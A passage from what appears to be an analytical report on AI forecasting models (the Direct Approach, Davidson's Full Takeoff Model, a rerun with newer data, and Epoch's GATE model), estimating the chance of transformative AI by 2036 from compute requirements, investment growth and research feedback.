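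Converting the forecasts into model inputs may have lowered the rates further. Hadshar inferred growth in spending from forecasts for 2024 and 2050, which treats those 26 years as one steady trend. If a forecaster expected spending to rise tenfold by 2030 and then stop growing, the model would use a growth rate of 9% a year and show only a 1.7-fold rise by 2030. This makes a considerable difference to the results for 2036, though little to those for 2070. The algorithmic rate has a different problem, because it comes from a question about training image classifiers, and some teams thought nobody would bother to make that more efficient.

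### Why the same people gave much lower answers directly

After the tournament, the institute asked the forecasters for the probability of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters said 3.75% and the experts 16%, whereas the model gives 53% and 65% with their inputs. If the forecasters were consistent, their probabilities for 2036 would be no higher than 3.75% and 16%.

Pessimism about spending and algorithms can't be the main reason these forecasters expected transformative AI so late, because the model still gave it more than even odds of arriving by 2070 with their own growth rates. They must have disagreed with something else in the model, such as the compute requirement or the assumption that enough compute suffices. Hadshar thinks it very unlikely that they would accept the model's assumptions.

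But much of the gap comes from the definition. The institute's question defined transformative AI by a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, while the model covers only compute. Someone could accept every number in the model and still doubt that factories, laws and customers would adapt fast enough for 15% growth. When the institute asked about cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound change, the answers for 2070 rose to 13% and 25%.

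Participants in the tournament also forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. According to Convergence Analysis, the superforecasters gave 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, and the AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%. With the experts' inputs, the model gives 49% by 2050, so on this question its estimate is within three points of theirs. For 2100, both groups gave higher probabilities than the model does with their inputs.

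These answers are too inconsistent to refute anything. Superforecasters gave 3.75% to growth above 15% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, which is impossible because the later deadline includes the earlier one. The experts made a larger mistake of the same kind, with 16% and 10%. The tournament also had no question about the compute requirement, so we don't know what value the forecasters would have chosen. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Henshall that superforecasters are reasonably accurate up to about two years ahead but that nobody knows whether this extends to questions like this one.

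### What would bring 2036 below ten percent

Changing the compute requirement can shift the forecast more than changing the growth rates can. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) tested this on the version of the model with a median of 2033. Assuming that human judges need only two to five times as much text as an ideal judge moved the median to 2076. Requiring AI to pass as a scientist over ten times as much text moved it to 2057. Changes that lowered the requirement had little effect, because the model already assumed that the training runs of 2023 had not met it.

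The requirement distribution is so wide that the probability for 2036 can be 10% or more even when the median is 2057 or 2076. The estimates below come from a simplified version of the current model, which puts effective compute in 2036 at about 10³⁶ FLOP, give or take three orders of magnitude. With default inputs, it gives a probability of just under 50% for 2030, compared with 57% from the full model, so the estimates could easily be off by ten points. They also include simulation runs in which transformative AI arrives by 2026, and excluding those would lower them.

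| Inputs changed | Rough probability by 2036 |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Judge needs 9.84 times as much text as an ideal judge (Epoch AI's 15th percentile) | 55% |
| AI must pass over 222,000 tokens (Epoch AI's 90th percentile) | 45% |
| Both of these | 10% |
| Superforecasters' spending and algorithmic progress | 20% |
| Superforecasters' inputs and the 9.84 judge | 7% |
| Superforecasters' inputs and 222,000 tokens | 2% |

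No single change here lowers the probability to about 10%. Combining a sharp judge with a long text does, as does combining either one with the superforecasters' slow growth. Convergence Analysis's judge, at two to five times the ideal, is stricter than any in Epoch AI's 80% range, but the simplified model still gives more than 30% if nothing else changes.

Barnett's early guesses support the same conclusion. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, he put the requirement at 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and thought 10⁴⁰ a reasonable hard upper bound. The model's central estimate of the compute supply in 2036 is above the whole 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ range. If the requirement were 10⁴⁰ FLOP, the probability of meeting it by 2036 would be about ten percent.

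Epoch AI has published a more cautious version of the model as a Python notebook. Convergence Analysis ran it and got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 43% by 2050 and a median of 2054. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 20% by 2036. With Epoch AI's corrected scaling law, the notebook gave 19% by 2030, 62% by 2050 and a median of 2044, and the same method gives about a third by 2036.

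For the settings that reach ten percent, the chance that the judge and the text length are both at least as demanding as in the table is 1.5% (15% times 10%), assuming, as the model does, that the two are independent. But both ranges come from polls of Epoch AI's staff, who could easily have set them too low if they underestimated how hard it is to write like a scientist.

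## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: how partial automation of research brings full automation closer

The Direct Approach projects spending, chips and algorithms forward at past rates, so its forecasts leave out any help AI gives to AI research. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 to include that help. An AI that can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work can probably do much of the work of designing chips and algorithms, which would speed the arrival of AI that can do the rest. With its default inputs, the model reaches 20% automation of cognitive work in about 2036 and full automation in about 2040. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website where anyone can rerun the model with different inputs.

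### Tasks and thresholds

The model divides cognitive work into tasks and weights each one by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI automates a task once developers have trained a system capable of it and there are enough chips to run copies in place of everyone who does it now. The supply of chips seldom delays automation, because the computers that train such a system can usually run many copies of it.

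Two inputs set the automation thresholds. The first is the compute needed to train AI that can do every task, which is 10³⁶ effective FLOP by default, assuming 2020 methods. The second is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between that requirement and the requirement for AI that can do 20% of tasks. The default gap is 10⁴, so training AI that can do 20% of tasks takes 10³² effective FLOP. The largest publicly known training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

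A formula in the model's code supplies the other thresholds. If R is the full requirement and u is the seventh root of the gap (about 3.7 by default), the requirements are

- 50% of tasks: R / u^4
- 20% of tasks: R / u^7
- 10% of tasks: R / u^8.5
- 5% of tasks: R / u^9.5
- the first task: R / u^10.5

With the model's default settings, AI automates no tasks below 10³⁰ FLOP, 5% at 4 × 10³⁰, 10% at 1.4 × 10³¹ and half at about 5 × 10³³. The code interpolates between these points on a logarithmic scale.

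The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude is thin, and Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible. Some of the evidence comes from Lukas Finnveden, who extrapolated the test scores of OpenAI's GPT models and found that they would master some benchmarks with four or five orders of magnitude less compute than others. Jobs vary more than benchmarks do, so his result suggests a wide gap.

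Evidence from human brains suggests a narrower gap. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his study, Davidson estimates that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. If that relationship held over a much wider range, a brain ten times larger would gain about 110 points, enough to go from doing very few jobs to doing almost any. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. But this treats ability as a single scale. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers that someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply in their head. If AI's abilities are as uneven as a calculator's, it could automate many tasks long before it could do them all.

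However, a company may find it too much trouble to hand over half of someone's job to AI, and so use AI very little until it can do nearly all of the job. The 20% threshold would then be close to the 100% threshold.

The gap also depends on the requirement, because the gap can't be larger than the distance between existing AI and full automation. Davidson would choose a gap of two or three orders of magnitude for a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP, and five or six for a requirement of 10³⁸ FLOP or more.

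### Research that gets harder

Effective compute grows in the simulation because people, and later AI, do research on hardware and software. Davidson models that research with semi-endogenous growth, a theory from economics in which research drives progress but each improvement takes more effort than the last. Its central relation is

quality ∝ (cumulative research input)^r

Each time the total research ever done doubles, quality doubles r times. Hardware quality is FLOP per dollar, which grew by about 28% a year for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Cumulative spending on chip research grew by 5.4% a year over the same period, so r is about 5.2. Software quality is algorithmic efficiency. The compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell at 52% a year while research input grew at perhaps 20%, so r is about 2.5. Davidson follows Cotra in halving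 this to 1.25, because researchers get quick feedback on ImageNet and would probably progress more slowly towards a system nobody has built yet.

With an r of 1.25, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1.74 times as much research as the one before. A field that stopped hiring would therefore make slower progress. If all its past work amounts to ten years at the current staffing level, the next doubling of cumulative research would take ten years and the one after that twenty. To keep efficiency growing at 31% a year, cumulative research has to keep growing at 25% a year.

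In the model, that growth in effort comes partly from what Davidson calls "wake up", the point at which investors and governments realise how much AI could be worth. He places it at 6% automation, or about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with the default inputs. After that:

- the growth of human input to software research rises from 20% a year to 25%;
- the growth of human and equipment input to hardware research rises from 4% to 17%;
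- the world's spending on AI chips grows by 22% a year;
- the share of those chips used in the largest training run doubles or triples each year until it reaches about 10%. (Davidson gives both a tripling and a growth rate that amounts to a doubling.)

Hardware improves slowly in response to faster growth in annual spending. FLOP per dollar would double every nine months if cumulative spending grew by 17% a year. But cumulative spending includes decades of earlier spending, so its growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%. At first, therefore, FLOP per dollar keeps doubling about every three years.

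Davidson based these rates on loose precedents, such as munitions output in the Second World War and the time needed to build a chip factory. He describes the estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Assuming a single moment of awakening is also a simplification, because investors' interest in AI grew gradually.

In the simulation, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about 12 years with human investment alone, but about five once AI contributes to research and economic growth.

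### Once round the loop

Suppose AI takes over a share x of research tasks. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, each of which now gets 1/(1 − x) times as many researchers. If AI keeps pace on the tasks it has taken over, research goes 1/(1 − x) times as fast.

AI could do much better than keep pace, since developers can run far more copies than there were researchers. How much the extra copies help depends on whether plentiful work on one task can make up for scarce work on another. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research, and each has a number called ρ that governs this substitution. At ρ = 0, unlimited work on the automated tasks would raise output without limit. The more negative ρ is, the more the human tasks hold everything up. With unlimited AI labour, research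 can go at most

1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

times as fast. Davidson uses ρ = −0.5, so the exponent is 3. The table gives both speeds. Its figures for 75% and 90% automation come from interpolating between the published thresholds.

| Share of tasks automated | Effective FLOP needed | Research speed if AI keeps pace | Research speed with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
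| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 10³² | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 7 × 10³⁴ | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 3.5 × 10³⁵ | 10 times | 1,000 times |

In one pass through the loop, larger budgets, better chips and better algorithms raise the effective compute of the largest training run by half an order of magnitude, roughly a year's progress from human investment. If AI could already do 5% of research, it can now do about 9%, and research speeds up by 5% (using the cautious column). This speedup hardly changes how long the next half order of magnitude takes.

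At 75% automation, the same step in compute raises the share to 86% and speeds up research by 78%. The next step therefore arrives much sooner and raises the share to 97%, which makes research 32 times as fast as it would be without AI, up from seven times. This gain is much larger than the gain from moving from 5% to 9% because all the researchers can now work on the few remaining tasks, whereas the earlier move frees few people and spreads them over many tasks.

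Early on, hiring adds more to the growth of research input than automation does. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares the two in a simpler version of the model without strong bottlenecks. If effective compute grows at 100% a year and AI does a fraction f of software research tasks, AI adds f × 100% to the annual growth of research input. Growth in human input adds up to 25%, so AI becomes the larger source only when it does about a quarter of the tasks. Davidson expects bottlenecks to raise that threshold somewhat.

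The table understates the gains at low levels of compute, because its thresholds apply to the whole economy and research is somewhat easier to automate in the model. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive work, it might do 40% of research. At high levels of automation, the last column overstates the gains. Hardware research needs laboratories and machines, and Davidson guesses that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would speed it up only about 100-fold if the equipment stayed the same. Software research needs computers for experiments, which additional AI researchers can't replace.

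Once AI does all the research, r determines whether software progress can keep accelerating without more chips. If r is 1.25, doubling the total amount of software research ever done makes algorithms 2.4 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.4 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs twice as much work but has 2.4 times the workforce, so it takes less time. If r is below 1, the workforce grows by less than the work does, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson expects r to fall as algorithms approach their limits, so any acceleration would eventually stop.

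Davidson's estimate of how fast this final stage could start depends on how many AIs could do research. He supposes that about 20,000 good human researchers now double algorithmic efficiency every two years, which takes 40,000 years of work, and that another doubling will take 100 times as much work by the time AI can do everything. If full automation took 10³² FLOP, well below the model's default, a tenth of the computers used for training could run about 100 million AI researchers. They would do the four million years of work in about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month. Experiments would surely slow them down, perhaps by a lot. Later work has tried to measure how strong this feedback is in practice.

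### The probability for 2036

The default date of 2040 is earlier than the 2044 in Davidson's summary, which uses the same requirement and gap. The difference comes mainly from running AI for longer. Generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and choosing the best improved OpenAI's results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Developers might therefore automate a task with a smaller training run, provided they have plenty of computers left to run the trained model.

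If full automation takes a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP, Davidson calculates that the computers available by then could run about 10 trillion human-level AIs. He thinks that using this computing capacity could reduce the training run needed by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and including this effect brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

For most inputs to the Monte Carlo simulation, half of the draws are more cautious than Davidson's best guess and half are more aggressive. The training compute requirement comes from Cotra's biological anchors, raised tenfold to represent full automation. Davidson also cut the probability that training needs more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%.

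*Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page on the model's website, puts the 20% point in late 2032 and the 50% point in early 2043. It gives no figure for the end of 2036, but a straight line between those points gives 32%. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 2045 instead of 2043, which would lower the figure slightly. Davidson also ran a more aggressive version with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, closer to what some of his critics believed.

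| | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of full automation | 2043 | 2033 |
| Probability by the end of 2036 | 32% | 60% |
| The same, given no arrival by the end of 2026 | 29% | 55% |

These probabilities are interpolated and could be off by a few percentage points. They are lower bounds on the probability of transformative AI if it is defined as a capability. The years that have passed without full automation barely count against the model, because it gave only about a 4% chance of full automation by the end of 2026.

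A third of the runs reach full automation by 2036, although the default run does not, mostly because the range for the requirement is so wide. In half of the standard runs, the surge in AI investment has still not begun by the summer of 2036, and 20% automation has a 45% chance of arriving by the end of that year. Those runs look too slow given the investment boom since 2023, and later runs with newer data give much earlier dates.

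The model omits some obstacles that would lengthen the forecast. In the simulation, companies adopt AI instantly, and people whose tasks are automated move to new ones at once. The model also omits limits on data, and more compute may not help if developers can't easily collect examples of the work they want AI to do. Davidson says sudden breakthroughs could make progress faster than the model shows, but he gives a large jump around human-level ability only about a 6% chance.

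### Why a wider gap brings an earlier date

If the full requirement stays fixed, widening the gap brings full automation forward. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of 10⁴, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP. With a gap of 10⁷, it reaches 20% at 10²⁹ FLOP, so it starts helping with research earlier. The period between 20% and 100% automation, which Davidson calls takeoff, gets longer but ends sooner. He found that settings that shorten takeoff by two years delay full automation by about three years.

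This follows from research feedback, but the threshold formula adds another effect. Every threshold depends on u, so raising the requirement for full automation while keeping the 20% threshold fixed lowers the thresholds for the easiest tasks. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶ but still thinks 20% of tasks need 10³². The gap becomes 10⁷ and u rises from 3.7 to 10. Although this person has learned nothing about easy tasks, the 6% threshold, where investors wake up, falls from 5 × 10³⁰ to 5 × 10²⁹, and the wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier.

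A critic who traced this result to the code found an even odder case. Starting from Daniel Kokotajlo's lower estimates, the critic raised the full requirement from 3 × 10²⁹ to 10³³ and the gap from 10² to 10⁵. Investors in the model woke up earlier, even though these changes raised the 20% threshold from 3 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

The critic then rewrote the formula so that the threshold for 10% automation is always 14% of the threshold for 20% automation, and the threshold for 5% is always 4% of it. The 50% threshold became a weighted average of the 20% and 100% thresholds. The constants make both versions agree at Davidson's defaults. If the requirement then rises to 10³⁹ with the 20% threshold fixed, the wake-up date no longer moves, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. Some of that extra time must come from the new 50% threshold, which is about 50 times higher than in the original.

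For 2036, the opposite change matters more. Suppose an algorithmic trick turns AI that can do 20% of tasks into AI that can do all of them, so the gap almost disappears and full automation needs only about 10³² FLOP. The published formula raises all the early thresholds to that level too. Investors therefore wake up three years later, which cancels most of the benefit, and full automation comes only a little over a year sooner, in about 2039. With the altered formula, the wake-up date doesn't change and full automation comes 3.4 years sooner, in 2036 or 2037, so whether this scenario comes close to the deadline depends on how the formula treats the easiest tasks.

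Davidson replied that if tasks bunch together above 20%, they should be expected to bunch together below it too. This is a fair reason to link the two ranges, but it hardly justifies the exact formula in the code. He chose that formula partly for convenience, and it conflicts with his own opinion that the distance from 1% to 20% automation is at least about as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. The default thresholds put less than two orders of magnitude between 1% and 20%, compared with four between 20% and 100%. When the critic changed the early thresholds to fit Davidson's opinion, full automation came a little over two years earlier. The criticism of the formula is therefore fair, but correcting it in this way would raise the probability of transformative AI by 2036.

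The critic's objection to the general lesson about wide gaps is harder to answer. One can widen the gap in the simulation without changing the other inputs, but evidence for a wide gap may also be evidence about those inputs. For example, the gap may be wide because companies struggle to fit AI into their work, which would also make it harder for plentiful AI labour to compensate for scarce human labour. Customers also might not pay for AI that needs enormous amounts of computation to run.

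To represent such a world, the critic widened the gap to 10⁷, lowered ρ from −0.5 to −1.25 and removed the option of running AI for longer instead of training it more. Full automation then came later than in the default run, despite the wider gap. Removing that option alone delays full automation by about five years, so it probably explains much of the difference. Even so, the example shows that full automation doesn't have to come early when takeoff is slow.

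Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation correlates some inputs besides the different kinds of spending. For example, a high requirement tends to come with a wide gap and slow growth in investment. But a correlation between the gap and ρ isn't among those he lists as most important.

### Settings that push the date past 2036

Since the default run reaches full automation in 2040, it takes favourable settings to beat 2036, and unfavourable ones only add to the delay. Davidson found that the requirement affects the speed of takeoff more than any other input, and it has a large effect on the date as well. These are his dates without the option of running AI for longer:

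| Training requirement | Effective FLOP gap | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 10³ | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 10⁴ | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 10⁶ | 2050 |

A requirement a million times larger delays the date by only 12 years, compared with 19 in Cotra's framework, which has no research feedback. The wider gap in the last row shortens the delay because AI begins to speed up research long before it can do the hardest tasks. Even with the lowest requirement in the table, the date falls after 2036. The aggressive Monte Carlo simulation shows that making a date by 2036 more likely than not takes a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP or some other large advantage.

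Weak substitution between tasks slows research most when AI has automated a large share of them. With ρ at −1.25, unlimited AI labour on 20% of research tasks speeds up research 1.5-fold instead of twofold, on half of tasks 3.5-fold instead of eightfold, and on three-quarters of tasks 12-fold instead of 64-fold. Weak substitution therefore prolongs takeoff but has little effect on when it begins. Stronger substitution couldn't make the default run meet the deadline, because that run reaches 20% automation only in about 2036.

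Low returns to research slow progress from the start. Davidson's range for r, the returns to software research, runs from 0.8 to 5. If human research grows by 25% a year, algorithms improve by 20% a year at an r of 0.8, compared with 31% at 1.25. Over ten years, the slower rate leaves effective compute half an order of magnitude lower, a delay of about a year, not counting the weaker feedback from AI research. At 2.5, the value that ImageNet implies, full automation comes about three years earlier than at 1.25.

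A related input is the penalty for working in parallel, since twice as many researchers may make less than twice the progress in a year. One can't simply assume a heavy penalty and leave the other inputs at their defaults, because past progress happened despite any such penalty. A larger penalty therefore implies a higher r to fit the same history, and the two partly offset each other.

The settings also can't represent investors losing interest, because investment in the simulation keeps growing until it reaches a cap. AI might automate the easy tasks, then run short of data for the harder ones and disappoint investors. Spending would then fall, and full automation could come well after 2036 even if the training requirement were quite low.

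## The simulations rerun with newer data, and Epoch's GATE model

Davidson set his inputs with data from 2022 and earlier, and some of them soon looked too low. In early 2025, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the Full Takeoff Model with newer values, which moved the model's projected date for full automation from 2040 to late 2028.

### Two changes to the inputs

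In Davidson's default settings, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI later found that the physical compute used to train leading systems was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year, so effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year. To match this, John raised the annual growth in the share of the world's chips used for training from 55% to 150%. He also raised the annual growth of research inputs, from 1% to 14% for hardware and to 140% for software. He did not change overall spending on chips, because the boom had not yet meaningfully expanded chip production.

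His other change cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that training them had taken about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 2.5% to full automation takes a little over five orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, which gives the new requirement.

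| Change to the default inputs | Requirement (effective FLOP) | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10³⁶ | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | 10³⁶ | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2 × 10³² | 2032 |
| Both | 2 × 10³² | Late 2028 |

Either change alone brings the default run inside the 2036 deadline. Someone who rejects the 2.5% guess can still get a date in 2034 by changing only the growth rates, which come from measured trends.

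### Checking the date by hand

Going from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10³² is an increase of 5.3 orders of magnitude. At 12-fold growth a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, that takes 4.9 years and ends in late 2029. The simulation reaches 2 × 10³² a year sooner, which fits John's estimate that AI's help with research brings the date forward by one or two years.

But the simulation doesn't sustain 12-fold growth. In John's updated run, effective compute rises by about five orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2028, or roughly sevenfold a year. This is probably because the model caps training at 10% of the world's chips, and a share that grows by 150% a year soon reaches that cap. At sevenfold growth, the hand calculation gives early 2031, so research feedback and the option of running AI for longer must bring the date forward by more than two years.

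Even so, feedback matters much less in the rerun than in the original. In the original, compute growing 2.5-fold a year would have taken until about 2051 to cover the 11.5 orders of magnitude between the largest training run of 2022 and a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP. Extra investment, longer running times and AI's help with research brought that date forward by 11 years.

Without any help from AI, effective compute has to grow 2.8-fold a year from 10²⁷ at the end of 2024 to reach 2 × 10³² by the end of 2036, and 5.6-fold a year to reach 10³⁶ by then.

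The growth in software inputs is harder to accept. John kept Davidson's value of 1.25 for r, the returns to software research, so threefold progress requires research inputs to grow 2.4-fold a year. Over four years, both the number of researchers and the computing power they use for experiments would have to grow 33-fold. The supply of good researchers surely won't grow that fast, though computing power might. If inputs had really been growing at 25% a year, r would have to be about 4.9 to explain threefold progress, which is almost the top of Davidson's range. A value that high would make progress less dependent on hiring and the feedback from AI researchers much stronger, so correcting the assumption could move the date either way.

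### The 2.5% guess

John cites two kinds of evidence that 2024 systems could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research. METR found that the best systems of late 2024 scored about as well on research engineering problems as human experts given four hours, at roughly a tenth of the cost. In interviews by Epoch AI, researchers expected short-term automation to come mainly through software engineering, which these systems did best. As a sanity check, John calculates that a researcher should be willing to pay about $500 a month for AI that could do 1% of their work, and he suspects many would pay more.

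None of this measures the share of tasks that AI could take over. METR chose problems with clear scores, and in its tests people improved far more than AI did when both had more time. A researcher may also pay for a tool that speeds up her work without handing any task over to it.

Within the model, the exact percentage matters little. A guess of 1% gives a requirement of about 5 × 10³², and by Davidson's thresholds a guess of 10% gives about 7 × 10³¹, a difference of less than one order of magnitude, or about ten months at 12-fold annual growth. John takes some comfort from this, but the stability comes from the shape of the curve. Davidson's formula puts only a factor of four between the first automated task and 5% automation, so almost any small percentage implies nearly the same requirement. If the distance from 1% to 20% is about as large as that from 20% to 100%, as Davidson believes,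 2.5% automation at 10²⁷ would imply a requirement of roughly 6 × 10³³.

John also applies a percentage of *research* tasks to a requirement for the whole economy. In the model, when AI can do 20% of research tasks, it can do only 6% of all cognitive work. Davidson's thresholds for automating 6% and 20% of the economy differ by a factor of 20, so the economy-wide requirement should perhaps be about 20 times higher. At 12-fold annual growth, that would add a little over a year.

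The most debatable step is inferring the compute needed for full automation from the compute needed for the first task. If AI could already do some research at 10²⁷ FLOP, Davidson's default threshold of 10³⁰ for the first task was too high. That could mean that full automation needs less compute than he thought, or that the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks is wider. John fixes the gap at six orders of magnitude, so lowering the first threshold also lowers the requirement for full automation. Keeping that requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP and widening the gap to nine orders of magnitude would fit the 2024 evidence equally well. This choice may not be decisive for 2036, because the original requirement gives a date of late 2034, and a wider gap makes full automation arrive earlier in Davidson's model.

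Later evidence tends to support the guess. In John's central scenario, AI automates at least 20% of research by the end of 2026. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up of AI progress at one company. Under Davidson's two formulas for research speed, that speed-up would require 41% automation if AI merely keeps pace and 16% if AI labour is unlimited. The estimate is indirect, but it is hard to reconcile with a model in which AI automates nothing below 10³⁰ FLOP. In his 2026 post *METR Time Horizons*, John wrote that METR's latest measurements suggested a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, or about 2029.

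### Three scenarios

John built three scenarios around the rerun, using spreadsheets because the interactive model made fine adjustments awkward. The spreadsheets leave out AI's help with research until about a year before full automation, when he adds it by hand.

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks that 2024 systems could automate | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% automation | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
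| Yearly growth of physical compute | About 4-fold | Slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold | Slows from 4-fold to 1.5-fold |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | Slows from 3-fold to 2.25-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Full automation | End of 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | 2035 or 2036 |

The aggressive scenario looks refuted, since none of the leading systems that Epoch AI tested in November 2026 could match an employee. The central scenario depends less on research feedback than its early date suggests. John calculates that without this feedback, the largest training run of 2029 would use 5 × 10³¹ effective FLOP, which he calls enough for roughly full automation. This is a quarter of his stated requirement, but training runs would reach the full amount less than a year later.

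The conservative scenario matters most for 2036, but its date is less certain. John gives 2035 in his summary, but in his description he gives 2036 as the year developers train the system that can do everything. Both dates meet the deadline, though the second leaves no margin.

Full automation in this scenario requires 10³⁵ effective FLOP. Physical compute rises by only three orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and 2035, and 11 years of slow algorithmic progress add about 1.9 more. That brings the largest training run to around 10³², a thousand times too small. With compute and algorithms each growing 1.5-fold a year by then, closing the gap would take until about 2044. John closes it in about a year, because AI speeds up research so much that better algorithms supply the missing factor of a thousand. Developers train the final system in their existing data centres.

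Whether AI could do that depends on how much it helps when it can do about half of all tasks. Davidson's curve puts a system at that point when it has three orders of magnitude left to cover in an eight-order gap. A rough calculation with his formula for unlimited AI labour gives about half a year to cover those three orders. If AI only keeps pace with the people it replaces, covering them takes about three years, and full automation arrives around 2038. Neither estimate accounts for research getting harder, which would lengthen both.

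On the other hand, the scenario's assumed spending already looks too low. Its largest data centres cost about $15 billion in 2035, although John expected AI investment across the industry to reach hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025 alone. He calls the scenario an "AI winter". After a reader questioned his costs, he agreed that data centres would very likely cost more than he had assumed. Higher costs weaken the case that a given training run is affordable.

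John attaches no probabilities to his three scenarios. His headline date of about 2030 is a mean that matches their simple average, but nothing justifies weighting them equally. A one in ten chance of progress slower than the conservative scenario would imply about a 90% chance of transformative AI by 2036, while a one in three chance would imply 67%. The scenarios leave out political decisions to slow AI down, which would lower both figures.

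Davidson's more aggressive Monte Carlo simulation gave 60% by 2036, with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP and his original growth rates. The rerun's requirement is 20 times higher, which would delay the default date by about three years at the old growth rate, but faster growth alone brought that date forward by more than five years. A Monte Carlo simulation centred on the rerun would therefore probably give at least about 60%.

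### GATE: investment as a choice

In Davidson's model, and so in John's rerun, investment follows fixed rules, such as the wake-up at 6% automation. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, March 2025) instead calculates how much it would be worth investing.

The model describes a feedback loop. Investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and algorithms, which raises the supply of effective compute. Some of this compute trains AI, and larger training runs produce AI that can do more tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks alongside people. This raises economic output, part of which is reinvested in chips and research.

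In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in compute, research and ordinary capital. The planner tries to maximize a typical household's total consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. In the basic version, the planner also has perfect foresight. Ege Erdil, who started the project at Epoch AI, said in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Close Are We to AGI?* that the model was designed this way because Davidson's fixed rules produced investment decisions that looked very unreasonable when the inputs were extreme.

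The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), models progress in algorithms as

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where S is algorithmic efficiency, I is spending on software research and θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ represents the penalty for working in parallel, and φ how quickly improvements get harder to find. When spending grows steadily, efficiency grows λ/φ times as fast, so this ratio plays the part of r in Davidson's model. Hardware follows an equation of the same form, except that better hardware improves only the chips bought afterwards, while a better algorithm improves every chip in use.

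Like Davidson's model, GATE lets longer running times make up for a smaller training run. In the paper's example, running a system trained on 10³⁰ effective FLOP for 100 times as long gives it the abilities of one trained on 10³¹. This substitution works over a few orders of magnitude at most, so a task far beyond the trained system's abilities still needs a larger training run.

In GATE, adjustment costs make each extra unit of compute more expensive the faster the world tries to expand its stock. These costs represent shortages in the chip supply chain, and the model applies similar costs to other kinds of capital. Without them, a planner who foresaw full automation would have little reason to spread the purchases out.

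### When GATE reaches full automation

Erdil said that full automation takes perhaps 10 or 15 years under default settings, with a requirement he recalled as 10³⁶ effective FLOP. Counting from 2025, that means 2035 to 2040. Another circulating estimate puts full automation in 2034 under median settings. That estimate is best treated as unconfirmed, because Epoch AI's announcement gives no year and 2034 falls just before Erdil's range.

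A rough calculation shows that the inputs lead to dates in the mid-2030s. The planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. An Nvidia H100 chip provides about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar, so spending all the money on chips at that price would supply 2 × 10³¹ FLOP a year, 4.7 orders of magnitude short of 10³⁶. The paper cites estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 9 to 16 months and that chips improve by about 35% a year. Together, these improvements would close the gap in 9 to 13 years, between 2034 and 2038. The calculation leaves out adjustment costs, which would delay the date. It also leaves out the build-up of chips and longer running times, which would bring it forward.

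Epoch AI calls the 20% figure unrealistic. Actual spending on compute was about 0.2% of world output, and in the same rough calculation, staying at that level would delay full automation by another four to six years. Investment will probably end up between these two levels, so GATE's default date is likely too early given the requirement it assumes.

The requirement of 10³⁶ may be too high. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) points out that GATE and Davidson's model both base it on the method of Cotra's biological anchors, so their agreement is not independent evidence. If John is right that 2 × 10³² is enough, GATE would reach full automation years sooner.

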